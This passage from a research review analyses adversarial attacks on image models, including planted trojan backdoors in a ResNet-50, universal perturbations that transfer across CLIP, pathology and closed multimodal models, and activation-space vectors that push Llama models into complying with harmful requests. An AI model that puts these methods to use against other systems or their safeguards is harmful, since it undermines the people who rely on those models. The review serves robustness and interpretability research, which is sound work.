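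As a control, the researchers cut patches from the middle of photographs of the target class itself, and 10.4% of these reached the 50% mark. Patches of objects that the network doesn't take for the target thus worked about two-thirds as often as actual pieces of the target. This suggests that the search is effective, but both kinds of patch covered about 15% of the image, and the network already confused the classes in each pair. Hiding part of an envelope may be enough to make it look like a carton. The published control doesn't measure this effect, though a control using random natural patches would have.

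The search did much worse between unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, such as a fire engine or a street sign, because a vehicle's vision system that made similar mistakes might overlook pedestrians. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. The natural patches were among the closest matches to the synthetic ones in the network's activations, so more of them should have worked if only the recognisable content of the synthetic patches mattered. Either the image collection lacked the right objects, or the synthetic patches contain something that natural objects rarely have, such as exaggerated or hidden details.

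SNAFUE can also find patches that fool a network but reveal little about its flaws. It got hippopotamuses classified as Indian elephants by pasting in images of African elephants, which the filter had failed to remove. For one pair of dog breeds, the patches shared brown fur, eyes, noses, green grass and blue backgrounds, and the researchers couldn't tell which of these mattered. A person still has to make the final interpretation. When the researchers tried using an image-captioning model and ChatGPT instead, the two programs identified the cats and the children but described the black and white birds only as birds, omitting the colours that probably mattered.

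### Planted trojans as a test with known answers

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in an ordinary network, so a researcher who finds some can't tell how many they have missed. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, solved this problem by planting 12 known flaws in a ResNet-50. Each was a trojan, or backdoor, which is a hidden association between a trigger and a wrong label. They planted the trojans by training the network for two more passes through ImageNet with a small share of the images altered. Its accuracy on clean images dropped by 2.9 percentage points.

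| Type of trojan | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley face makes any image a bullfrog | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| Style | A texture or style applied to the whole image | Jaguar markings make any image a vizsla, a dog breed | 82.0% to 100% |
| Natural feature | An object that already appears in the photograph | A fork makes any image a cicada | 30.8% to 42.8% |

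There were four trojans of each type. Half of the patch and style trojans worked on only one source class. For example, a pasted strawberry made the network classify red wolves as geese. To keep the network from learning to classify every image with a strawberry as a goose, the researchers also pasted strawberries into images of other classes and left those labels unchanged.

They then tested nine ways of generating images that might reveal a trigger. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. The others included pixel-level patches, a method from backdoor detection, SNAFUE and two kinds of feature-level adversary. The first kind was the 2021 method, and the second, new to this study, retrained the generator so that it could produce many different patches quickly.

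The judges were 1,000 people, split into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The best single method led people to the right trigger 49% of the time across the 12 trojans. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% of the answers came from real recognition and the rest were guesses. The two kinds of feature-level adversary and SNAFUE did best on average, with one version of feature visualisation close behind. People who saw the images from all nine methods did better than with any single method, but the margin was not statistically significant.

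None of the methods revealed the style trojans. Most of them produce a compact object, which may not show a texture spread over the whole image well, and people may also struggle to recognise such a texture as the cause of an error. The four options for feature visualisation had mixed results. Images of the target class's own output unit helped people more than images of the inner units that fed into it most strongly. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a combination of units, so images of single units mostly show distracting features.

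In a separate test, the researchers gave 16 saliency methods images that already contained the trigger, an advantage the other nine methods did not have. A saliency method marks the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. The researchers measured how well the marked area matched the trigger's true position. Most of the methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes, consistently beat it.

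The benchmark could make the methods look better or worse than they are. People who can pick out a fork from eight options may still be unable to name it from the images alone. Networks also tend to learn planted trojans very strongly, which could make trojans easier to find than natural flaws. But a tool that misses a trojan might be good at finding other kinds of flaw. The sample is also small, with 12 trojans in one network.

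### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, in which other researchers analysed the same network. One task was to beat the 49% record with a new method, again with 100 people choosing from eight options. Yun and co-workers set a new record by retraining the generator, as in the 2023 study, and also comparing the trojaned network's predictions with those of a network without trojans.

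The other task was closer to real debugging. The network contained four more trojans of the natural-feature type, and the organisers revealed only their target labels. Entrants had to identify the triggers without a list of options, using any method they liked. Five teams submitted guesses.

| Secret trigger | Label it produced | How often the trigger worked | Teams that named it |
|---|---|---|---|
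| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 of 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 of 5 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 of 5 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 of 5 |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were correct. This rate isn't comparable with the 49%, because the guessers were researchers who had built the tools and could study the network for as long as they liked, while the survey participants saw only ten images per trojan.

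Yun and co-workers named all four triggers, and so did Angus Nicolson, whose method, TextCAVs, produces words instead of pictures. It converts the CLIP embedding of a concept's name into a direction in the trojaned network's activations, then measures how quickly the score for a class, such as "drum", rises as the activations move in that direction. Nicolson used a language model to generate a long list of words and kept those to which the trojaned network was much more sensitive than an ordinary network.

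The team that used SNAFUE identified only the spoon. For the punching bag, it guessed boxing gloves, which seem to be a natural companion of the target rather than a planted trigger. The African elephants posed a similar problem. Tagade and Rumbelow also had similar difficulties with a method that adjusts pixels directly and assumes little about what a picture should look like. They found that the strong, ordinary features of the target class tended to hide the trojan.

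Their choice to make few assumptions points to a general problem with recognisable adversaries. A generator makes patterns easier to describe, but it may do so by turning something the network responds to into the nearest familiar object. Another team went further, describing its recovered trigger in words and using a diffusion model to redraw it. Casper and colleagues judged these pictures the most realistic, but a realistic picture may not match what the network learned. The competition's organisers could check each guess against the known trigger, but a natural flaw has no known trigger, so guesses about it can only be checked with a copy/paste test or something similar.

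### A flaw in one network or in many

Most of these results each come from a single network. The traffic light fooled one ResNet-50, the 5,000 automated attacks targeted one ResNet-18, and the benchmark and the competition used one trojaned ResNet-50. The saliency test also included a VGG-19, but the researchers had planted the same patch trojans in both networks, so their shared weakness is not evidence of what networks learn on their own.

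In the only direct test of cross-model transfer, from the 2021 work, Casper and colleagues made disguised patches using seven networks together, including AlexNet, VGG-19, a vision transformer and two adversarially trained ResNet-50s. They then tried the patches on an ordinary ResNet-50 left out of that group. Many failed, but a "sizable fraction" gave the target class a mean confidence above 0.1, which is about 40 times the baseline for natural images, though well short of reliable control. The researchers displayed the best five of 64. As with the black-box toaster patch, making an attack on many networks at once favours whatever they share, and two of the seven had the same architecture as the test network.

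This test shows that some feature-level patches transfer, but not that the networks share the flaw a person would infer from the patch. A crane-like patch could fool one network through its colours and another through its texture. The copy/paste attacks are a better test because anyone can give the same picture of a bee and a traffic light to a hundred networks without their gradients. The published results for that example cover only the ResNet-50.

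The work on SNAFUE provides some indirect evidence that at least some associations between objects and classes recur in different networks. Casper and colleagues collected nine successful copy/paste attacks from three earlier studies, including three attacks from the study of InceptionV1 and three from the work on ResNet-50. They then searched for natural patches that would produce the same errors in their ResNet-18. They succeeded in all nine cases, and in most of them the search found features similar to those in the original study, although the researchers judged the similarity by eye. All three networks were trained on ImageNet, so the recurring associations could come from its photographs, as the cats and cartons may.

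They left out a fourth attack from the 2021 work, "involving patches making traffic lights appear as flies", because its examples had not caused the intended error. This description doesn't quite fit the bee experiment, in which the traffic light was the pasted object, but it may well refer to it. If so, the result for one photograph of a bee did not generalise to other bees, even in the network where the researchers found it.

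The most successful competition entries would be poorly suited to finding shared flaws. Nicolson and the team led by Yun both looked for differences between the trojaned network and an ordinary one. That works well for a planted trojan, which only one of the two networks has. If both networks had learned from ImageNet that cats go with cartons, the comparison would not reveal that association.

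## Single perturbations that disrupt many foundation models

Casper and colleagues mostly looked for flaws in one network at a time. A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data and reused for many tasks, so a flaw in one can reach every system built on it. Two studies from 2025 tested whether one faint pattern could disrupt many foundation models at once. Huang and colleagues tested models for ordinary photographs and linked the pattern's appearance to the models' training data. The other team tested models for microscope images and drew the bolder conclusion that separately trained models had converged on a similar way of representing tissue.

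### How CLIP matches images with text

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose embeddings have the same length, so a picture and a sentence can be compared directly. In training, it receives a batch of images with their captions. The loss for image *i* is:

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σ over k of exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

Here s(i, k) is the similarity between image *i* and caption *k*. The temperature τ, which is learned in training, sets how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose a batch has two captions, and the image's similarity is 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 to the other. If τ is 0.05, the fraction in brackets is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Training lowers the loss by moving each image towards its own caption and away from the others. A matching term does the same for each caption.

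CLIP can classify images without training on a particular list of labels, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence such as "an image of a dog" for each class, and CLIP picks the label whose sentence embedding is closest to the image's embedding. Researchers have since trained many variants of CLIP with other architectures and data.

### Making one pattern on a pool of encoders

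X-Transfer, the method of Huang and colleagues, applies the embedding loss described earlier to several source encoders at once. For a pattern δ, it minimises:

E over x of [ (1/k) · Σ over i of sim( f_i(x + δ), f_i(x) ) ]

Each f_i is one of *k* source encoders, and the limit on δ is 12. The method averages similarities rather than embeddings, so encoders with different embedding lengths can contribute to the same loss.

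The source encoders come from a pool of 16, 32 or 64, and at each step the method uses only the *k* with the highest scores:

score = R_i + √(2 ln n / n_i)

R_i is a running average of the similarity between encoder *i*'s embeddings of clean and perturbed images. A high value means the pattern isn't fooling that encoder yet, so the rule favours the encoders that are hardest to fool. The other term favours encoders that the method has rarely picked. In that term, n_i is the number of times it has picked encoder *i*, and *n* is the total number of picks.

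Suppose the method has made 100 picks, including ten of each of two encoders whose averages are 0.9 and 0.4. Their scores are 1.86 and 1.36, so the harder encoder, with the 0.9 average, has priority. If the method had already picked it 40 times, its score would be 1.38, almost equal to the other encoder's.

### Results on nine unseen encoders

Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on nine CLIP encoders that were in none of the pools. Five came from OpenAI's original release and four were later variants. The table gives the relative performance drop in percent, averaged over the nine encoders. The last column is for the task of finding the right caption for a picture.

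| Source encoders | Zero-shot, average of eight datasets | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Finding captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4 | 31.2 | 88.3 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 69.2 | 56.0 | 97.5 | 63.7 |
| 32 | 73.6 | 62.8 | 97.6 | 70.1 |
| 64 | 75.6 | 63.4 | 97.8 | 71.8 |

The average combines very different results across datasets. A pattern from one encoder removed nearly all of the accuracy on CIFAR-100 but less than a third on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 images are tiny and must be enlarged for CLIP, so they have little fine detail to compete with the pattern. The study doesn't report a test with random noise of the same strength, which would show how much of the drop comes from the images being easy to disturb.

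Increasing the pool from one source encoder to 16 added 20.8 percentage points to the drop, while increasing it from 16 to 64 added 6.4. When Huang and colleagues picked encoders from the pool of 16 at random, the drop was still 66.9%, so 18.5 of the 20.8 points came from having the pool and only 2.3 from choosing the hardest encoders. These results don't support their description of the reward for hard-to-fool encoders as the main driver of the method's success.

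Optimizing the pattern against one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16 at every step, and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8. The choice of loss matters much more. ETU, an earlier attack with a loss designed for CLIP, caused a drop of 49.8% with one source encoder and 48.2% when Huang and colleagues used the pool of 16. A variety of source models evidently helps only if the loss can use what they have in common.

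Larger pools also have more in common with the test encoders. Two of the nine test encoders share a training dataset with at least one source encoder in the pool of 16, compared with three for the pool of 32 and four for the pool of 64. The pool of 64 also includes a slightly different version of one test encoder, trained on the same dataset. Some of the gain from larger pools may therefore come from this overlap. It can't explain the whole effect, because no encoder in the pools was trained on the dataset used for OpenAI's five encoders, and X-Transfer beat the earlier attacks on all nine test encoders.

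One of those earlier attacks derived its pattern from three ordinary ImageNet classifiers, all convolutional and none trained on captions. The pattern still caused an average drop of 50.8% on the CLIP encoders, slightly more than X-Transfer achieved with a single CLIP encoder. At least part of the shared weakness therefore depends on neither the transformer architecture nor learning from captions. CLIP encoders with adversarial training largely resisted the X-Transfer pattern, so the weakness doesn't extend to every network.

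### Agreement on a chosen wrong answer

Targeted attacks can show whether a perturbation also moves different encoders toward the same wrong answer. Huang and colleagues made targeted patterns for ten sentences, such as one about a great white shark flying over a bridge. They added the target sentence to each dataset's list of labels and counted a success when an encoder's output for the image was closer to the target than to any other label. With 64 source encoders, the attack succeeded on 80.4% of images on average across the nine unseen encoders. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 other labels, the rate was 57.2%.

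The CLIP encoders agree much more than the classifiers Zhang and colleagues tested with their "sea lion" pattern, which rarely produced that label in networks other than the one it was made on. The CLIP encoders must share some sensitivity to the same evidence for the target, even if only to certain shapes and colours. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why CLIP encoders agree more. CLIP encoders learned from captions instead of labels, but the sea lion pattern also came from a single network, whereas X-Transfer could keep whatever worked on dozens of them.

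### From encoders to vision-language models

Huang and colleagues also applied the untargeted pattern to four vision-language models, which take an image and answer in text. Each model feeds the output of a CLIP-type image encoder into a language model. The table gives the relative performance drop, in percent, for the pattern made with the pool of 64.

| Model | Image encoder | Captions, MSCOCO | Captions, Flickr30k | Questions, OK-VQA | Questions, VizWiz |
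|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1 | 52.8 | 53.7 | 67.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6 | 25.7 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 53.3 | 46.8 | 28.3 | 41.7 |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 29.6 | 24.7 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

The largest drop in captioning was 64.1%, for BLIP2 on MSCOCO. On the VizWiz questions, the same pattern removed 67.3% of BLIP2's score but only 4.0% of MiniGPT-4's, although both models use the same type of image encoder. Resolution may explain part of the gap, because Huang and colleagues had to stretch the 224-pixel-wide pattern to 448 pixels for MiniGPT-4 and 364 for BLIP2. But OpenFlamingo and LLaVA share an encoder and an input resolution, and their drops on MSCOCO captions still differed by almost a factor of two.

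An image encoder's vulnerability to a perturbation can carry over to a larger system that uses the encoder, but the amount of harm also depends on the rest of the system and on the task. The results are weak evidence that models trained for different tasks represent images similarly, because the image encoders were mostly trained before they were connected to a language model.

### Differences within the CLIP family

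Patterns made on CLIP's convolutional encoders worked poorly on its vision transformers, but patterns made on transformers carried over to convolutional encoders. Huang and colleagues also found that the ten encoders the selection rule picked most often were mostly transformers, which they attribute to transformers being harder to fool. Ye and colleagues found the same asymmetry in transfer between ordinary classifiers.

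Training data could explain some of the asymmetry in the X-Transfer pools. Every ResNet in them was trained on the smallest datasets, of about 12 or 15 million image-caption pairs, while most of the transformers were trained on hundreds of millions or more. Two of the earlier attacks, ETU and C-PGC, help separate the effect of data from that of architecture, because both have versions made on OpenAI's ResNets and on its ViT-B/16, all trained on the same dataset. Their ResNet patterns caused average drops of about 25%, and their ViT-B/16 patterns about 50%. For these two attacks, architecture seems to matter even when the data is the same, although seven of the nine test encoders were transformers, which favours patterns made on a transformer. A third attack, AdvCLIP, caused drops of only about 3% with either kind of source, so it doesn't help separate the two effects.

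Transfer also varies among the transformers. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) tested perturbations that change which parts of an image seem to explain CLIP's answer. Those made on ViT-B/32, which divides the image into larger squares, transferred most widely, while those made on the bigger ViT-L/14 were more specific to that model. Huang and colleagues similarly found the ViT-B encoders to be relatively good sources, though none was good enough to replace the pool.

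A different attack barely transferred between encoders. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026), the attacker alters a nearly blank image, a few pixel values at a time, until one encoder treats it as similar to a chosen target. Images made for CLIP's ViT-B/16 succeeded 93.9% of the time on that encoder, 1.1% on CLIP's ViT-B/32, and 0.6% on DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without captions. Images made for DINOv3 transferred no better to CLIP.

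Two encoders from the same family can therefore have many weaknesses that they don't share. Each nearly blank image only had to work by itself on one encoder, so the search didn't select for weaknesses that other encoders might have. X-Transfer excludes most unshared weaknesses because its pattern has to work on many photographs and many encoders. Its success shows that shared weaknesses exist and that a search can find them, but it is little evidence of how common they are among all the ways to fool an encoder.

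### Buildings, book covers and cheese

Untargeted perturbations usually look meaningless, but the ones from X-Transfer resemble buildings mixed with nonsensical text. The shapes became clearer as the pool grew, and the clearer patterns disrupted models more. To see how an encoder classifies the pattern, Huang and colleagues added it to images from several datasets and recorded the labels that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 assigned most often.

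| Dataset | Most common label on perturbed images |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ray, the fish (99.2%) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Ice warning (76.0%) |
| SUN397 (scenes) | Cheese factory (30.7%) |
| ImageNet | Jay (18.0%) |
| Food101 | Cheese plate (16.7%) |

They conclude that people and encoders interpret the pattern very differently. Comparing only the labels exaggerates this difference, because an encoder's answer has to be one of the dataset's labels. Food101 has no label for a building, so "cheese plate" may be the closest food. The SUN397 result is more surprising, since that dataset has labels for many kinds of building and the encoder still labeled the pattern a cheese factory.

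The vision-language models could answer more freely, and their captions came closer to what people see. LLaVA, which uses the same ViT-L/14, correctly described one photograph as a river with mountains behind it. After the researchers added the pattern, it called the same photograph a book cover with a river and a building. The other three models also answered with titles or covers of books and albums. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that the encoder's output still contained information about buildings and text that a single label can't express.

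To find out where the buildings come from, Huang and colleagues repeated the attack with four CLIP encoders that other developers had fine-tuned on aerial and satellite images. The new patterns looked like aerial images, whether the attack optimised them on ImageNet photographs or aerial ones. This is good evidence that a pattern's appearance depends more on its source encoders' training data than on the images the attacker uses. The choice of images also made little difference to the attack's success. The average drop was 69.2% with ImageNet photographs and 65.4% with MSCOCO photographs.

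The aerial experiment supports the idea that perturbations transfer between CLIP encoders because the encoders learn from similar collections of web images, become sensitive to similar content, and fail on a pattern full of it. Huang and colleagues suspect this is why buildings are especially effective, but nobody has counted the buildings in those collections. A stronger test would be to train two encoders on the same collection, with the buildings removed for one, and compare the patterns that fool each.

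### One pattern for seven pathology models

Pathology foundation models turn small squares of a digitised tissue slide into embeddings, which other software uses to recognise tumours or types of tissue. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a universal perturbation called UTAP for seven of them. Like X-Transfer, UTAP is optimised to minimise the similarity between the embeddings of clean and perturbed images, but its limit is looser, at 20 instead of 12. The team optimised the pattern on 900 images in about 13 minutes on one graphics card. Using 100,000 images gave no significant improvement.

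For each model, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on embeddings of clean images to recognise nine types of tissue from colorectal cancer patients. Without changing the classifier, they then added the pattern to images from 50 other patients. A pattern made on UNI2-h reduced that model's accuracy from about 97% to 12.27%, close to the roughly 11% expected from random guessing among nine classes. The same pattern reduced Virchow2's accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.42% to 48.69%. These are relative drops of 87%, 74% and 50%.

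Random noise within the same limit had almost no effect on any of the seven models, so the disruption must come from the pattern's structure. The pattern also had to be universal to work on new images. When Wang and colleagues fitted a separate perturbation to each image, accuracy on those images fell to zero, but accuracy on unseen images stayed at 95%.

Several of their experiments show a trade-off between damaging the source model, UNI2-h, and damaging the others. While computing the gradients, they masked random parts and dropped the transformer's attention step, which combines information from different parts of the image. This pushed the pattern towards disrupting local features. Without these measures, the pattern did more damage to UNI2-h and less to the other models. As the optimisation steps got larger, the damage to UNI2-h kept growing, while the damage to the other models peaked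 at a medium step size and then declined.

The team drew a new source model from the pool every eight steps. As they enlarged the pool, the damage to models outside it became broader and more even, while the damage to each model inside it decreased. This agrees with X-Transfer's results, although there were only seven models in total, so a pool of six left just one for testing.

The pattern was less effective on different tissue. On images of six tumour types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, accuracy fell by only about 20% across the models. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness doesn't depend on the dataset. The effect does extend beyond the colorectal images, but the loss was far smaller, so either the pattern is partly specific to those images or the new task is harder to disrupt.

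### Whether the pathology models have converged

Because one attack works on many independently trained models, Wang and colleagues infer that the models "have all converged on a similar scheme" for representing basic features of tissue. But the models have other things in common, which weakens this inference.

Developers trained all three models above with DINOv2, which uses no labels or captions (Mishra and Lotter, 2025, *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*). In this method, one network learns to match another's output on altered or partly hidden versions of an image.

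| Model | Architecture | Source of the training slides | Accuracy with the UNI2-h pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | ViT-H | Mass General Brigham | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | ViT-H | Memorial Sloan Kettering | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | ViT-G | Providence | 48.69% |

The best argument for convergence is that these models were trained on slides from separate sources, so they didn't just memorise the same images. But they share a training method and have closely related architectures. The other four models add less independent evidence than four unrelated models would, because one is the earlier version of Virchow2 and the other three come from a single company, Bioptimus. One of those three, H0-mini, was made by distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one.

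Mishra and Lotter also checked the inference directly. They gave each model the same 50,000 tissue images, in five batches of 10,000, and measured the distance between every pair of embeddings within a batch. If two models represent tissue alike, images that are far apart in one should also be far apart in the other. They measured this agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means that both models put the distances in the same order. Among the six pathology models they compared, UNI2 and Prov-GigaPath were the most alike, with an average correlation of 0.555 over the five batches. Of the other five models, UNI2 was the least similar to Virchow2.

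The UNI2-h pattern did much less damage to Prov-GigaPath than to Virchow2, even though the best available measurement of similarity places UNI2-h's representations closer to Prov-GigaPath's. This is the opposite of what we would expect if similar representations were the reason for transfer. Architecture fits the result better, because UNI2-h and Virchow2 are both ViT-H models and Prov-GigaPath is not. But two target models are far too few to settle the matter, and Prov-GigaPath may be harder to fool by any method. The attack could also exploit something in the early layers that distances between final embeddings don't capture.

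How similar such models appear also depends on the measure used. Chanda and Madiraju (2026), in *MOSAIC*, compared 12 encoders with seven measures. At 20× magnification, the same as that of the colorectal images, the average similarity on one collection of slides was 0.498 by linear centred kernel alignment and 0.779 by a form of canonical correlation analysis. By the first measure, the encoders were less alike at 20× than at lower magnifications. "Converged" seems too strong for encoders that are only moderately similar by several measures.

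The models' wrong answers don't provide much support for convergence either. Wang and colleagues report that the pattern spread the classifiers' probabilities over the wrong tissue types differently for each model. That doesn't rule out a shared representation, because the attack had no target and each model had its own classifier. But the study lacks the agreement that made X-Transfer's targeted results informative.

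The models may also have something simpler in common, the way they divide an image into squares. A vision transformer first turns each small square into a list of numbers. The UTAP pattern often has a visible grid, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its alignment with the edges of these squares. A pattern tuned to this first step could disrupt any transformer with the same grid, whatever it had learned about tissue. If shifting the pattern by half a square removed most of the damage, the grid would be responsible.

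The most useful missing control is a vision transformer with the same grid, trained only on everyday photographs. Mishra and Lotter used such a model as a baseline, and its representations had little in common with those of most pathology models. If UTAP disrupted it too, the shared weakness couldn't come from a common representation of tissue. Wang and colleagues also left convolutional models for future work, so the pattern remains untested on pathology models that don't divide the image into squares. Attacks that directly change a model's internal activations offer another way to investigate the source of the shared weakness.

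### Newer encoders and closed models

Later work suggests that transfer depends heavily on how closely models are related, even within the same series. The Segment Anything Models (SAM) outline objects in images. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) reports that existing attacks perform differently on SAM and its successor, SAM2, and attributes the gap to differences in architecture, including SAM2's connections between video frames. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) states that attacks designed for SAM fail on SAM2.

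In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026), by contrast, a universal perturbation made on SAM3 transferred strongly to SAM3.1. SAM3.1 is an update that accepts the same kind of text prompt and uses the same method to determine whether an object is present, so this is closer to testing a new version of the same model than an independent one.

Closed commercial models are a harder test, because an attacker can't choose source encoders that are known to resemble them. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) created patterns intended to make a model describe any image as if it were a chosen target picture. They used several public image encoders as sources and a perturbation limit of 16. For each of 100 target pictures, they optimised one pattern on 20 images and tested it on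 30 others.

The commercial model captioned both the perturbed image and the target, and the attack counted as a success if the similarity between the captions exceeded 0.3. On unseen images, the success rate was 61.7% for GPT-4o, 56.7% for Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% for Claude. The threshold is lenient, since the average similarity for GPT-4o was only 0.27, and its caption contained all three of the target's keywords in 9.9% of cases and at least one in 52.0%.

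Two other results make it unlikely that the scoring alone produced these successes. An earlier attack that fits its perturbation to a single image succeeded 93.0% of the time on GPT-4o with that image, but only 3.3% of the time when Lu and colleagues applied the perturbation to a new one. Their own pattern's success on unseen images rose steadily, from 9.0% when it was made from two images to 61.7% when it was made from 20, even though its success on the images used to make it fell from 95.0% to 85.5%. A pattern made to work on more images seems to rely less on the details of any one of them.

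These patterns show that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 share some sensitivity with public encoders, and that this sensitivity is specific enough for a perturbation to convey part of a chosen meaning. Since their makers haven't published the image encoders, outsiders can't tell whether the encoders are closely related to CLIP or developed the same sensitivity independently. Claude's much lower rate could mean that its encoder is less similar to the public ones, but it could equally come from how the system resizes or processes an image before encoding it.

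## Why some attacks transfer between networks and others do not

Every attack described so far changes an image, either in a file or in front of a camera. An attacker with a copy of a network can instead change the activations inside it. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, call the first kind a data-space attack and the second a representation-space attack. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer to other networks, but representation-space attacks can do so only if the networks' representations are aligned. If they are right, two networks could fail on the same images even though their activations point in unrelated directions.

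### One function, two representations

Gupta and colleagues prove this for a very simple network:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of activations that the network computes for image x, and w holds the weights that combine those activations into one score. They build a second network from the first using an invertible matrix Q:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹ φ(x)

w̃ = Qᵀ w

The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same score to every image. If Q is a rotation, the second network's activations are a rotated copy of the first's.

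Any change to the image must therefore affect both scores equally, but adding a perturbation δ to the activations changes the first score by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ).

Suppose one network represents a photograph as (3, 1) and uses the first number as its score for "cat". A second network represents it with the same numbers in the opposite order, (1, 3), and uses the second number. Both scores are 3. If an attacker adds (−4, 0) to both networks' activations, the first network's become (−1, 1) and its score falls to −1. The second network's become (−3, 3) and its score is still 3. But if the attacker instead alters the photograph so that the first network computes (−1, 1), the second computes (1, −1), and both scores fall to −1.

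Reordering the hidden units in a layer of a real network, along with the weights attached to them, doesn't change what the network computes, so there is no reason to expect two training runs to produce the same order.

Gupta and colleagues calculate how much of the attack's effect on the first network carries over to the second under a random rotation. The average is zero, because the perturbation is as likely to raise the second network's score as to lower it. The typical size of the effect, ignoring its sign, is about √(2/(πH)) of the original, where H is the number of activations. With 512 activations this is 3.5%, and the chance of keeping at least a fifth of the effect is below 1 in 13,000. By their formula, the typical harm falls as 1/√H and the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially with H, although they describe the harm as falling exponentially.

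The proof explains why representation-space attacks fail to transfer, but it assumes that the two networks compute the same function, which guarantees that data-space attacks transfer. Separately trained networks agree on most ordinary photographs but may disagree on perturbed ones. For example, Nakkiran's perturbations changed only pixels, yet they rarely fooled a freshly trained network. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a rotation.

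### Ten classifiers with different random seeds

To test the idea on real classifiers, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, each to about 95% accuracy. The networks differed only in the random seed used for training. The researchers took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make the networks assign all 20 to another chosen class. They optimised it on one, three, five or seven networks and tested it on networks they had left out.

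The data-space attack added the perturbation to the pixels. The representation-space attack added it to the activations of one layer, and the remaining layers then finished the computation. The experiments covered four layers and four limits on the perturbation's size.

The pixel perturbations produced the target class in the unseen networks about as often as in the source networks, or slightly less often. The activation perturbations also worked on their source networks but rarely on the others. Those added at the earliest layer occasionally transferred to some extent, perhaps because the networks' representations have diverged least there. Raising the size limit made the activation perturbations stronger on the source networks but did not improve transfer.

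Using more source networks didn't help either, which is surprising given how much X-Transfer gained from a pool of encoders. Geometry may explain why. Suppose seven networks each have one direction that leads to the target class, and all seven directions are at right angles to each other. A vector midway between them has a cosine of 0.38 with each, so a large enough perturbation along it could fool all seven. But it would exploit seven separate weaknesses, so there would be no reason to expect it to work on an eighth network. An attack's success on many source networks is therefore poor evidence that they share anything, and testing for that requires networks left out of the optimisation. The same is true of pixel attacks.

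This was an easy test for the data-space attack, because the networks shared an architecture and a training set. The perturbations may also have been large. The limits ran from 0.25 to 1.0. If these are on the usual 0 to 1 pixel scale, the smallest limit would allow each pixel value to change by about 64 brightness levels, and the largest would let the attacker replace the whole picture. Any accurate classifier would give the target label to a replacement picture of the target class. The failure of the representation-space attacks to transfer is more informative, because changing only the random seed was enough to cause it.

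The experiment doesn't show that orientation was the only obstacle. A researcher could test this by finding the rotation that best maps one network's activations onto the other's for ordinary images, then applying that rotation to the perturbation. If the attack then worked on the second network, the two networks would have the same weakness in different coordinates.

### When aligned representations restore transfer

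Gupta and colleagues found representation-space attacks that do transfer, though in language models rather than classifiers. They placed 80 vectors in front of a harmful request's own vectors and optimised them to make the model comply. The vectors rarely worked on independently developed models of the same width. They then made 13 closely related models by fine-tuning one Llama model on three datasets and saving it at several stages. The attack transferred consistently between these models.

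They compared the models' representations of 100 texts in two ways. The first was the cosine between two models' activations for the same text, averaged over the texts. It was above 0.9 for any two of the fine-tuned models and below 0.05 for independent ones. The second was centred kernel alignment (CKA), for which they give this formula:

CKA = Tr(KL) / √( Tr(KK) · Tr(LL) )

K contains the inner product of the representations of every pair of texts in one model, and L contains the same for the other model. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is high when texts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

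CKA exceeded 0.99 for the fine-tuned models but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent ones, so some models between which attacks failed were almost as similar by CKA as those between which attacks worked. As the proof shows, rotating a model's activations doesn't change their inner products, so two networks can have a CKA of 1 even if representation-space attacks don't transfer between them. Average cosine does depend on orientation, and it separated the two groups cleanly.

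The high CKA scores may also be partly an artefact. The printed formula leaves out the centring step, which subtracts the average representation. If the calculation left it out too, a large component shared by the representations of all texts would raise the score towards 1 for almost any two models.

### Embedding losses and image jailbreaks

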